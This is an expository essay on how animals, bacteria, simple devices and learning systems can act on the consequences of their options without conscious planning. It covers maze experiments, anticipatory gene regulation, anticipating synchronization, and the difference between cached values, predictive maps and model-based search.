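# Sensitivity to the consequences of alternative actions without conscious foresight or planning

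## What the claim says: acting on the consequences of options without awareness of them

A rat in a T-shaped maze has found better food in the left arm than in the right on earlier runs, and now it turns left. Its choice fits what each arm would have brought, so the rat behaves as if it had weighed the two outcomes. Bacteria, people and trained neural networks can behave this way too, and psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this behavior requires. The rat may represent what lies down each arm and compare the two, or it may consult a record of how past turns went, or follow a rule that doesn't refer to the future. In each case, the rat may or may not be aware of anything while it chooses.

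*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a preprint on how to look for represented futures inside language models, lists three possible sources of the rat's left turn: deliberate consideration of both paths, a cached response to a familiar stimulus, and a local decision rule. An observer who sees only the turn cannot tell which of these produced it. Even an observer who could tell would know only how the consequences came to affect the choice, not whether the rat was aware of them.

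### A counterfactual test

A system is future-sensitive if its choice depends, through the evidence that has reached it, on what would follow from its options, including those it does not take. We can apply this counterfactual test to the rat before we know its mechanism. If the right arm had led to the better food, and evidence of this had reached the rat, it would have turned right.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same idea to formally define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. Ice makes it slip to the opposite side one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability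 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese were on the right only one time in ten, the two probabilities would swap, so a mouse with evidence of the change should go left.

Changing the ice is the more informative experiment because it changes only the effect of the action. If the mouse slipped three times in four, going left would be the better way to reach the right-hand square, and a mouse that had learned this should go left even though the cheese hasn't moved.

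The condition about evidence matters because a rat can't be expected to respond to food that an experimenter swapped behind a closed door a second ago. Kenton and colleagues write that the mouse must be "aware" of the change, but they use the word to mean that it has received evidence, not to describe its mind. A note explains that the mouse could become aware in this sense by learning over repeated trials. The condition doesn't specify how the animal learns of the change. A rat that changes its turn after fifty disappointing runs is future-sensitive, and so is one that changes after a single glimpse of the new food, although the difference between them is a clue to the mechanism.

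A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet the definition. It reduces the flow as well as anything could, but if someone widened the pipe, the rock would not change to fit. A record of what the rock did would not show this, so the definition has to cover what would happen under other conditions.

### Why nothing runs backwards in time

Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) argue in *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past* that information about possible futures can guide an animal's behaviour without the future causing the present, because the animal has that information before it moves. They think the behaviourists, who wanted to explain behaviour by stimuli and responses alone, confused this kind of guidance with causation by the future, which is suspect because the effect would come before its cause. One behaviourist, Karl Lashley, wrote in 1923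 that a scientific account of behaviour would show no influence of the future on the present.

They call the representation of possible futures prospection, and their minimal version is a conditional, "If X, then Y". In a fuller version, behaviour B has outcome O with probability p in circumstance C and state S. Prospecting means generating and evaluating such conditionals. The rat at the fork would hold something like "if left, then the good food" and "if right, then the poor food". Both would be present states of its brain produced by past runs.

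Lashley trained rats to turn left for food and then removed the part of the motor cortex that made left turns possible. The rats made 270-degree turns to the right instead, some of them rolling or dragging paralysed limbs. If they had learned a motor habit, they should have stalled at the fork. This is good evidence that they had not learned a movement, but it does not show that any rat compared the two arms of the maze.

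Experiments on avoidance come closer to showing behaviour that depends on a conditional about something that never happens. An animal hears a tone, a shock follows five seconds later, and the animal learns to jump a barrier as soon as the tone starts. On the behaviourist account, the tone has become frightening and the animal jumps to make it stop. On the cognitive account, the animal expects that if it jumps there will be no shock. The two accounts make different predictions about a practised animal, which always jumps in time and so never receives another shock. If the behaviourist account is right, the tone should gradually stop being frightening and the animal should stop jumping. The animals were still jumping after hundreds of trials, and Seligman and colleagues conclude that they had acquired a representation of the future.

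The result does count against the fear account, but it supports a represented future less strongly than they suggest, because an animal with only cached values would also keep jumping. A cached value is a stored number for how well an action has turned out, with no record of what the action leads to. Staying put has a very low value, and since the animal no longer stays put, nothing corrects that value. The animal therefore keeps jumping without representing that it will be shocked if it stays.

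Some psychologists thought the framework claimed too much. Fukukura, Helzer and Ferguson (2013), in *Prospection by Any Other Name?*, agree that prospection is important but hold that it is compatible with deterministic accounts of the mind, including those on which much of thought is automatic. Sripada, Railton and colleagues (2013), in *Reply to Comments*, answer that their framework presupposes no view about determinism. An account of future-sensitivity need not settle this dispute. Even if the rat's history completely determines which way it turns, the turn may still depend on what each arm leads to, because the rat got its evidence about the arms through that history.

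### Looking ahead and looking back

"Counterfactual" is also commonly used about the past, as when someone who regrets a remark imagines how the evening would have gone without it. Seligman and colleagues ask their readers to imagine walking from the front door to the nearest supermarket, and also to recall something that turned out badly and work out what would have made it go better. They count only the imagined walk as prospection, though they cite brain-imaging studies in which imagining the future and reasoning about what might have been activate overlapping regions.

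*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) rejects the contrast between supposing a different choice before acting and supposing one afterwards. If a decision procedure outputs b, then the supposition that it outputs c is contrary to fact both before and after the choice, and c only seemed possible to the agent. This may well be right about the logic, but the two exercises still make different demands. Regret requires remembering what one did and how it went, and comparing that with an imagined alternative, while the rat can turn left without doing any of this.

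Sensitivity to the consequences of options may not require any counterfactual thought. An experimenter who swaps the food and compares the rat's turns is comparing two situations, but the rat can pass this counterfactual test without ever having considered an alternative. Sion warns against inferring from such a test that the system itself reasons counterfactually.

### Three readings of "without conscious foresight or planning"

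The phrase can mean that the system makes no predictions, that it predicts but does not plan, or that it plans without being aware of doing so, and these claims differ greatly in strength.

If the claim is read as involving no prediction, nothing inside the system represents what its options would lead to. Instead, natural selection, a designer or simple feedback has shaped its responses according to their consequences. To establish this, one has to show that the system has no other mechanism for producing the behaviour, not just that this kind of mechanism could produce it.

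There is a mathematical limit on how far this reading can stretch. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, in an environment that it observes fully and whose rules stay fixed. Suppose that on every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. An investigator can then give it either-or goals and note which branch it goes for. Each choice reveals which branch the agent is more likely to complete, and enough choices pin down the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

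$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.05 when *n* is 201. An agent's choices reveal a more accurate model when the agent performs better and its goals are longer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents, for which goals built from only two different sub-goals are enough.

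Richens and colleagues also prove a converse for agents that serve only immediate outcomes. If an agent is optimal only for goals due right after its first action, its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. So the reading with no prediction is hard to defend for versatile agents but remains open for narrow ones, and a rat that has to find one meal in one maze is narrow as far as that task goes. Their main theorem also shows less than the paper's title may suggest. It shows that the agent's whole pattern of choices carries the information in a model, but not that the agent runs the model, or generates even a single future state, when it chooses.

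Systems that act on a stored estimate predict without planning. From here on, planning means choosing by generating the states that the options would lead to and comparing them. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on a device that, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, was to extrapolate from tracking data to where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device only predicted and had no options to compare. Animals and programs can also store estimates of what usually follows an action, or only of how rewarding it is. A cached value is the most limited case, since it forecasts an amount but no event.

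To support this reading, an experimenter must find information about the outcomes inside the system before it acts, and show that the choice depends on that information and that the system did not work the outcomes out on the spot. For this reason, Sion distinguishes whether a system contains information about possible futures, whether it actively constructs that information, and whether the information influences what it does. A researcher who can read an untaken route from a network's internal activity has evidence that the network contains such information, but the network may never have constructed the route step by step and may not use it.

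Planning without awareness is the most demanding reading of the claim, because it requires showing that the system generates and compares outcomes and, by separate evidence, that it is not aware of them. A person's inability to explain a good choice does not show that unconscious planning produced it, since they would be equally unable to explain a choice based on a stored value. An animal that has been shown to be unable to plan may still be able to predict outcomes.

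### What "aware" can mean

To ask whether there is something it is like to be the rat is to ask about phenomenal consciousness. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* explains this sense of consciousness by saying that it probably feels like something to be a bat but probably doesn't feel like anything to be a stone. The paper uses "awareness" as a synonym for consciousness in this sense and avoids "sentience" because some people use it to mean mere responsiveness. Future-sensitivity is a kind of responsiveness, so under that usage any future-sensitive system would be sentient by definition.

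A system has access awareness of information when that information is available for report, for reasoning and for the control of many kinds of action. Seligman gives a detailed example from his own thinking. In about thirty seconds at his computer, he considered playing bridge online, helping to teach his children about the Silk Road, eating some leftover Moroccan chicken, carrying on with the article and planting tulip bulbs. He could give reasons for and against each one. For example, the chicken was high in calories and he had a large dinner ahead, and the bulbs might rot but the ground was soggy. This is explicit planning, in which the agent is aware of the options and outcomes it compares and, if it has language, can report them. Seligman and colleagues think that most prospection is implicit instead.

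Someone can also be aware of a future as their own. Episodic foresight means imagining a particular event as something one will experience. Many psychologists treat it as one half of "mental time travel"; the other half is remembering past episodes. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) calls mental time travel an explicitly conscious ability, and reports compelling evidence that only humans have it, as well as some conflicting evidence. Bulley, in *The History and Future of Human Prospection*, likewise distinguishes mental time travel from the prediction involved in perception or in learning from reward. Episodic foresight also takes more than access awareness. A traveller can know that the last train leaves at 23:40, reason from that fact and tell others, without picturing herself on the platform.

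Planning tests measure none of these. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) includes "planning competence" and multi-step puzzles such as Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes into place, but each is a single entry in a long list that also covers play, practice and optimism. This limited role seems about right, because solving such a puzzle shows only that a system can solve puzzles with many steps. A system that fails may still be conscious, as an animal in pain may be even if it could never plan an escape.

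Claims that awareness is absent need support too. Sion notes that a computation which represents future consequences need not involve subjective experience, but this doesn't show that a given computation lacks it. He also notes that when a probe fails to find something in a network, the failure is evidence against that probe's target under those conditions, not against its presence anywhere in the network. The lack of a report from a rat is weaker evidence still, because a rat could not report its experience if it had any. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, offers the right kind of support by arguing that a system could act and respond to moral reasons without phenomenal consciousness. Pointing out that a system is simple, or that engineers built it, does not provide such support. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires a living body has a reason to deny it to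 machines, but then has to defend that view.

### Four cases

A thermostat switches the heater on when the room is cold. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) did much to make such devices respectable examples of purpose. Wiener had come to understand purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and a goal. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat fails the test because it does not adapt, and keeps switching the heater on as the room gets colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass when treated as one system.

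A device that also uses a weather forecast can start the heating before a cold night. It contains a prediction, and its choice depends on what would follow from leaving the heater off, at least as far as the weather goes. But if the heater were reversed, the device would fail just like the simpler model, because it has no way to get evidence about the heater. It therefore makes sense to ask which changes a system is sensitive to, as well as whether it is future-sensitive. If the device also learned how the room responds, calculated the temperature at six o'clock with and without heating, and selected the option with the better result, it would be planning.

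A bird that flies south before the cold looks more far-sighted than either. Suppose it has never seen a winter and leaves when the days shorten. It would leave even in a year when staying was safe and food was plentiful, because the days would shorten as usual. On its first journey, it therefore fails the test for the same reason as the thermostat. Natural selection has the role here that the designer has for the thermostat. If staying had been the better option over many generations, the bird's descendants would stay. William James called such instincts "blind", but he added that in an animal with a memory, no instinctive act stays blind once the animal has repeated it. A bird in its second autumn might have learned something about what the journey leads to, so it would need a fresh test.

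The chess player is clearly sensitive to the consequences of her options. She wants to take a knight, sees that she would lose her queen to the reply, and moves a pawn instead. If that reply were not available, she would take the knight, without any retraining. If she went through the possible moves in her head and can recount them, this is explicit planning. In a five-minute game, she might make the same pawn move at a glance and supply the reasons afterwards, and an observer could not tell the difference from the move alone. A conventional chess program also generates and compares positions. Its programmers can point to the code that does this, so we know that it plans, but not whether it is aware of anything.

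## Anticipation that contains no prediction

The migrating bird on its first journey south does not meet one influential definition of an anticipatory system. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued in 1985 that such a system must contain a predictive model of itself and its inputs, and must change what it does now to suit what the model predicts for a later moment. *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) illustrates this with a baseball player running to catch a high ball. On Rosen's account, the player needs something that takes in the state of the ball, derives where and when it will land, as mechanics would, and turns the answer into a place to run to. Such a player would be predicting but not planning, like Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft device.

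Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, distinguish implicit from explicit anticipation. In implicit anticipation, evolution or a designer has produced reactive rules that work so well that the system seems to act on knowledge of the future, although it has none. Implicit anticipation fits awkwardly with their definition of anticipatory behaviour, which must depend on "predictions, expectations, or beliefs about the future". They are mainly interested in explicit systems.

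They divide explicit anticipation by what the predictions are for. Payoff anticipation predicts only how rewarding each action will be, as in a program that picks its moves by their cached values. Sensory anticipation supports perception. Someone reaching for a cup in the dark can compare the touch she expects with what she feels, and notice if the cup isn't there. State anticipation uses predicted situations to decide what to do. The form that needs the least computation simulates only what will happen if the system carries on as usual. A driver who foresees that keeping her present speed will make her hit the car ahead can brake without considering any other future. Planning is a kind of state anticipation that needs more computation because it simulates several alternatives.

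### How selection ties a response to an early signal

Implicit anticipation can evolve where one event reliably comes before another. It would be useless in an unchanging environment, as *Biological Prescience* points out, and it is most useful when an organism responds slowly. If a cell needs twenty minutes to build the proteins for a new food, and a signal arrives twenty minutes before the food, a mutation that makes the signal start production lets the cell have the proteins ready when the food arrives. The link arises by mutation and is inherited, so no cell has to learn it.

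Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, simulated this process. Their artificial organisms were networks of genes, RNAs and proteins that mutated at random. Making the protein that harvested food used a lot of energy, so it produced a net energy gain only when food was present. Organisms that gathered enough energy duplicated, and each new copy replaced the organism with the least energy. In one of the harder environments, food appeared shortly after either of two signals alone but never after both together.

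For roughly the first five million time units, no organism matched its harvesting to the food. Later mutants responded to one signal in the absence of the other, and a gene duplication eventually led to a network that handled both signals. This network had 31 links, 11 of them essential. The first signal led to a protein that started production of the harvesting protein's precursor but kept the precursor inactive. When the signal stopped, the blocking protein soon broke down, and the harvesting protein appeared as the food arrived. If both signals came at once, they inactivated the proteins that would have started production.

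Tagkopoulos and colleagues call such networks "internal representations" of the environment. The wiring carries information about which signals used to precede food. But no part of the network represents upcoming food separately from making the protein, and the delay is just the time one molecule takes to decay. The network is therefore consistent with the interpretation that it contains no prediction.

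### Bacteria on their way through the gut

The same paper reports experiments on *Escherichia coli*. When a mammal swallows this bacterium, its surroundings first warm from below 30 °C to 37 °C, and oxygen falls later, as the bacterium moves into the gut. A cell that reacted only to current oxygen levels would keep its machinery for using oxygen until the oxygen fell. Tagkopoulos and colleagues warmed cells from 25 °C to 37 °C in a bioreactor while keeping oxygen plentiful, at 18%, and measured gene activity across the genome. The cells turned down genes for aerobic respiration and turned up genes for an enzyme complex that works better in low oxygen. This response seems to make sense only if the warmth serves as an early signal of falling oxygen.

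A general stress reaction is unlikely to explain this result. The researchers compared the gene changes after an oxygen drop with those after other disturbances, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.39 for warming but only 0.11 for osmotic stress and −0.06 for ultraviolet light. However, a drop in oxygen also switched on genes that protect against heat, although in the gut the warmth comes first. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the cells also exploit the fact that warmth and low oxygen occur together. This is reasonable, but it makes the result less clear as evidence of anticipation.

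The sugar experiments in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) give clearer evidence on this point. In the gut, *E. coli* encounters lactose first and maltose about three hours later. Lactose switched on the genes for digesting both sugars, while maltose switched on only its own. If the bacterium simply reacted to any sugar by preparing for all of them, maltose should have switched on the lactose genes too. Cells already exposed to lactose also did better when moved to maltose. The same paper reports anticipation in baker's yeast.

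Both groups then let the bacteria evolve under new conditions. Mitchell and colleagues grew *E. coli* on lactose with no maltose to follow. After 500 generations, the early response to maltose had disappeared, according to National Geographic's *Microcosm Week*. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* takes the loss as a sign that the response reduces fitness when it brings no benefit. This seems right, since selection would have been unlikely to remove a harmless response.

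Tagkopoulos and colleagues reversed the pairing. They raised the temperature and, 40 minutes later, raised the oxygen from zero to 21%, so cells that responded to warming by preparing for low oxygen were preparing for the wrong change. In fewer than a hundred generations, the population's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than half. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the response to warming and the response to an oxygen drop was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. At 44 minutes the values were 0.39 and 0.06. The two responses are therefore not chemically bound to occur together. The researchers acknowledge that some pattern in the wild other than the trip into the gut may have created the link.

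In a later experiment, selection produced such a link from scratch. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* describes bacteria that evolved to cope better with the toxic herbicide paraquat after exposure to the sugar rhamnose. They had alternated between the two substances for about 850 generations. This is strong evidence that selection can produce anticipation, but it doesn't show how common anticipation is. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* identifies only two earlier studies that found it in this species. In its own tests with seven carbon sources from the gut, 67% of cases matched the expected pattern, so a substantial share of plausible links were missing.

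### Weak and strong anticipation

Daniel Dubois, whose work Stepp and Turvey build on, calls anticipation weak if it comes from a model of the system being anticipated, and strong if it comes from the lawful behaviour of that system itself. The names may mislead, because weak anticipation is the kind Rosen required and needs a more complex mechanism.

The baseball player can catch the ball without a model. If he stands where the ball will come down, its image rises at a constant speed on an imaginary screen in front of him. If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind him, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. By running so that the speed stays constant, he will be in the right place when the ball arrives, without having known beforehand where that was. His view at each moment depends on both the ball and his own running, so Stepp and Turvey treat the two as a single system.

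Their wider motive comes from ecological psychology, which tries to explain perception and action without internal representations. *Lecture 26* (2026), a commentary on Turvey's final lecture on perception, describes prediction as relying on loans of intelligence that the theorist can never account for. The worry is that a predictive model can work only if it already has the knowledge that the psychologist set out to explain.

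### A follower that runs ahead of its driver

Stepp and Turvey's main example is anticipating synchronization, in which one system drives another and the driven system runs ahead. Let x be the state of the driver and y the state of the follower:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x)$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f(y) + k\,\bigl(x(t) - y(t-\tau)\bigr)$$

The function f gives the natural motion of each system, τ is a delay, and k is the strength of the coupling. The coupling adjusts the follower's motion to reduce the difference between the driver's current position and the follower's position a time τ ago.

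Suppose y(t) = x(t+τ), so that the follower is always where the driver will be after a time τ. Then y(t−τ) = x(t), so the coupling term is zero and the follower's equation reduces to dy/dt = f(y). This holds because y is the driver's path shifted in time, and the driver satisfies the same equation at every moment. So y(t) = x(t+τ) solves the equations. For example, if the driver moves at 2 metres per second and the delay is half a second, the follower travels one metre ahead. Neither equation refers to a later time, and the follower never simulates the driver's future before moving.

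A solution is of little use if the slightest disturbance destroys it. Write e(t) = y(t) − x(t+τ) for the follower's error. When the error is small,

$$\frac{de}{dt} \approx f'\bigl(x(t+\tau)\bigr)\,e(t) - k\,e(t-\tau)$$

The term with k corrects for an error that is already τ old. For a driver at constant speed, f′ is zero, and errors die out exactly when kτ is between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57). With a delay of half a second, k must stay below about 3.1 per second. If k is any higher, the follower keeps correcting after the error has gone and overshoots by more each time. In a chaotic system, small errors also grow by themselves. If they grew at a constant rate *a*, k would have to be greater than *a* and τ shorter than 1/*a*. In Stepp and Turvey's simulations of a chaotic driver, anticipation likewise fails as the delay grows.

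Physicists have built a similar system with two lasers. The transmitting laser receives its own light back after a delay, while the receiving laser gets the transmitter's light almost at once. The receiver therefore reacts to the light before the transmitter does, so its fluctuations come first even though influence runs only from transmitter to receiver.

It is less clear that the follower contains no model. In the equations above, it has the same f as the driver, so it is effectively a working copy, and an engineer could read the driver's future from it. Stepp and Turvey answer that the two systems need not be alike, and show a simple spring anticipating a chaotic driver. But they also report that mismatched parameters make anticipation less reliable, so resemblance does help. The follower seems to carry information about the driver's future without generating a prediction as a separate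 step and then consulting it.

Some evidence suggests that people behave like the follower. *Emergence of Anticipation at Multiple Time Scales* (Stepp, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which participants tracked a chaotically moving target with a cursor that lagged behind their hand. Their behaviour was consistent with the equations. This does not rule out an internal model, because models and coupled systems explain many of the same observations, as Stepp and Turvey say.

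### Keeping the cue and changing what follows

The main objection to counting any of this as sensitivity to consequences is that these systems respond to what used to follow a signal, not to what would follow now. Stated this way, the objection would also exclude the rat in the maze, which relies on past runs. Unlike the bacterium, though, the rat can change its response through its own experience.

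We can test whether anticipation contains a prediction by keeping the cue the same and changing what follows it. In the reversed environment, warmth was followed by more oxygen, but *E. coli* cells of the original strain still turned down their aerobic genes. They grew more slowly than the evolved strain, and the gap was widest just after the oxygen rose. The population changed because variants with a weaker link between warmth and aerobic gene activity left more descendants, and living through the change did not make the original cells any better prepared.

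Some bacteria do reverse a response within their lifetime. *The cognitive cell* describes *Myxococcus xanthus*, which starts to build fruiting bodies when its nutrients fall, before they run out, and stops if they rise again. But it stops because the cue has changed. To pass the test, it would have to stop building when fruiting bodies no longer helped, even though nutrients had fallen as usual.

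The mathematical follower does no better. When the driver in one of Stepp and Turvey's simulations suddenly changed course, the follower made a large error. The coupling keeps correcting the follower, so it can recover and even synchronize with a new driver. But suppose x is daylight and y switches on a cell's photosynthetic machinery before dawn. If light began to damage the machinery, y would still rise before dawn, because the equations contain no term for harm or benefit. The follower also has no options to choose between, and nothing it does affects the driver, so the events it anticipates are not consequences of its actions.

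The baseball player comes closer to being sensitive to the consequences of his actions, because his running changes what he sees. If a gust moves the ball, its image changes and he adjusts. But a net hung in the ball's path doesn't affect the image until the ball hits it, so a player who followed only the optical rule would keep running. A real player who noticed the net would stop, so he must use something besides the rule.

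Defenders can reply that the sensitivity belongs to the lineage, so we are testing the wrong thing. The Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* presents the sugar experiments this way, with natural selection as the "teacher" that conditions single-celled organisms. The reply has force, because if what follows the warmth changes, the lineage responds differently within a hundred generations. The same reasoning credits a thermostat's sensitivity to the thermostat and its designers together. But defenders must then accept that the individual cell is not future-sensitive with respect to that change. The lineage's sensitivity is also slow and rather limited, because a lineage gets evidence about an option only when some mutant takes it, and the consequences have to recur often enough for selection to act on them.

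Stepp and Turvey reply instead that strong anticipation belongs to the organism and its environment as one system. This describes the player and the ball fairly well, and it explains why looking for a forecast inside the player's head might be a mistake. But it also makes the consequences part of the system. An experimenter who changes what follows the cue therefore changes the system too, so the test can no longer show whether the organism would have acted differently.

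## Stored values, predictive maps and search: how experiments tell them apart

A rat that usually turns left in a maze can learn to turn right. It might switch only after turning left and finding poor food many times, or it might switch on its very next run after learning elsewhere in the maze that the left arm is no longer worth visiting. Psychologists have long interpreted an immediate switch as evidence that the rat worked out where each turn would lead. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) question this interpretation in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. They show that a stored prediction could produce some of the same behaviour with much less computation when the rat chooses.

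### Three ways to put a value on a turn

Suppose the left turn leads through room A to room X, which holds 10 units of food, and the right turn leads through room B to room Y, which holds 4. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from reward, Q(s, a) is the total reward an animal can expect after taking action a in place s. The three computations produce this number in different ways.

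A cached value takes the least work to use, because the animal just looks it up. In Q-learning, a standard way of learning such values, the animal takes action a in place s, arrives in s′ and finds reward r there. It then corrects the stored value:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The prediction error δ is the difference between the animal's new estimate of the action's value and the value it had stored. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the animal adds to the stored value at each update. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. We can set it to 1 here, so that food counts the same however many rooms away it is.

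Suppose α is one half and an untrained animal keeps turning left. On its first run, it has no value stored for room A, so the value of the left turn stays at 0, while the value of going on from A to X rises to 5. The value of the left turn rises to 2.5 on the second run and 5 on the third. It gradually approaches 10, but each increase requires another run from the fork. The activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain resembles δ, which is one reason neuroscientists think brains cache values.

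A predictive map, or successor representation, keeps a record of where an action leads. *Reward Bases* derives it by adding up the rewards that follow from each place. Let **r** be the list of rewards in all the places and T the table of probabilities of moving from one place to the next, given how the animal usually chooses. The values of the places are then

$$V = \mathbf{r} + \gamma T\mathbf{r} + \gamma^2T^2\mathbf{r} + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2T^2 + \dots)\,\mathbf{r} = M\mathbf{r}$$

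The rewards factor out, so the animal can store M, which says where it tends to end up, separately from how good those places are. For actions, the same idea gives

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

where M(s, a, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the animal can expect after taking action a in s, with later visits discounted. For the left turn, M contains a 1 for A, a 1 for X and a 0 for each room on the right. Room A has no food, so the left turn is worth 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. The animal can learn M by the same sort of correction as in Q-learning, as *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out, with visits taking the place of food. Whether people and animals really learn it this way is unsettled, according to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*.

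Model-based search stores only single steps, such as "left at the fork leads to A" and "A leads to X", and puts them together when the animal has to choose:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in s leads to s′. Q appears on both sides of the formula, but the animal now computes the Q on the right instead of retrieving a stored number. It does this by applying the formula again from s′, and so on to the end of the maze. This is planning, and it takes a lot of computation, since a maze with two exits from every room has 1,024 different routes of ten steps.

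### Changing the maze away from the fork

All three computations give 10 for left and 4 for right as long as the maze is unchanged. An experimenter can tell them apart only by changing something and letting the animal learn about the change without making a complete run from the fork.

In the emptied-room test, the experimenter puts the animal straight into X, where it finds no food, and then returns it to the fork. The stored value of the left turn is still 10, because the animal hasn't turned left since the change. The map still predicts a visit to X but now multiplies it by zero. Search follows the left turn through A to X and also gives the left turn a value of zero.

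In the swapped-rooms test, X and Y hold their original amounts of food, but the experimenter has moved the passages. The animal is placed first in A and then in B, and learns that A now leads to Y and B to X, so turning right is now better. An animal using cached values would still turn left, and this time so would one using a predictive map. Walking through A and B has corrected the map's predictions for those two places, but its prediction for the left turn still includes X, and only a run from the fork would correct it. An animal using search would turn right straight away, because it works out where each turn leads from the steps it has just learned.

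| Computation | Emptied room: value of left, right | Swapped rooms: value of left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10, 4: turns left | 10, 4: turns left |
| Predictive map | 0, 4: turns right | 10, 4: turns left |
| Model-based search | 0, 4: turns right | 4, 10: turns right |

An animal that turns right on its first run after visiting the emptied room has used more than values stored from actual runs. It could equally have searched or used a predictive map. Turning right after the swap is stronger evidence for search, because a map learned only from actual runs would lead the animal the wrong way.

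The map can also fail when only the rewards change, because it records where the animal goes given how it usually chooses. Suppose room B has a second door, leading to an empty room Z that the animal never enters. The experimenter puts 20 units of food in Z and lets the animal discover this from B. Turning right is now worth 20 to an animal that would take the second door. But the map for the right turn contains no visits to Z, so the value computed from it is still 4.

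### Rehearsal between runs

A learner that consults only cached values at the fork can pass both tests if it practises in between, through offline rehearsal. In Dyna, a design by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that Russek and colleagues describe, the learner rehearses by applying its usual update to steps it remembers or simulates, as if they had just happened.

In the swapped-rooms example, suppose the animal has learned that going on from A is now worth 4 and going on from B is worth 10. While resting, it rehearses "left at the fork, arrive in A" and "right at the fork, arrive in B", again with a learning rate of one half. After one rehearsal of each, the stored values of the two turns are both 7. After two, left has fallen to 5.5 and right has risen to 8.5. Back at the fork, the animal compares these values and turns right, without looking ahead to either room.

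Adjusting to the emptied room takes slightly longer, because the change at X affects the value of left only through the value of A. If the animal rehearses the step from A to X and then the step from the fork to A, it needs three rounds to lower the value of left from 10 to about 3.1, below the 4 for right. It must also rehearse with the new information about X, because replaying an old memory of finding food there would raise the value again.

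So an animal can pass the swapped-rooms test without planning when it chooses. Rehearsal could reasonably count as planning in advance, since it generates future states, but the choice itself is a lookup. Timing can help experimenters distinguish rehearsal from search. An animal that depends on rehearsal should do worse if it has to choose immediately after learning about the change, while an animal that searches needs no rest but should take longer to choose. Rehearsal can also improve the map. Russek and colleagues propose one version that updates the map by replaying experience offline and another that updates it by computation at the moment of choice. Both make up for the map's weakness when the passages change.

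### Making the reward worthless

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson turned the logic of the emptied room into the standard laboratory test, outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early version in which rats first learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats developed an aversion to the food. The rats could then press the lever as before, but no food came.

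Experimenters withhold the food during the test because a rat with only cached values would otherwise taste the food it now dislikes, lower the value of pressing and slow down. Without food, such a rat learns only that pressing now brings nothing, which would also reduce pressing for food it still likes. They can control for this by training an animal on two levers with different foods and devaluing only one of the foods. If the animal then prefers the lever for the other food, a general loss of appetite or interest cannot explain the preference.

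Moderately trained rats pressed less for the food that had made them ill. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that this reduction requires knowing that the action produces that outcome and evaluating the outcome in light of current needs. (Whether the evaluation has to involve a conscious feeling is a separate dispute.) The rats therefore predicted something specific about what pressing would bring. But lever pressing involves so few steps that a map linking the lever to the food would be enough to make this prediction.

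Rats that had trained long past the point of learning the task kept pressing for the devalued food. Psychologists call such behaviour habitual. Habits form with less training if the reward becomes available only after varying intervals of time. On such a schedule, extra presses bring little extra food, so the rats experience a weaker link between pressing and eating.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the effect of training under tighter control. In the study, 27 mice, with their heads held still, learned to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same early training, one group spent two days and the other seven on a schedule with varying intervals that averaged 30 seconds. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had worked for, and before another test, to the other flavour.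 In each test, the mouse had the lever for ten minutes but received no rewards.

The mice with two days of training pressed much less after filling up on their own flavour than after filling up on the other. The mice with seven days of training showed no significant difference. Both groups had drunk before each test, so fullness alone cannot explain the result.

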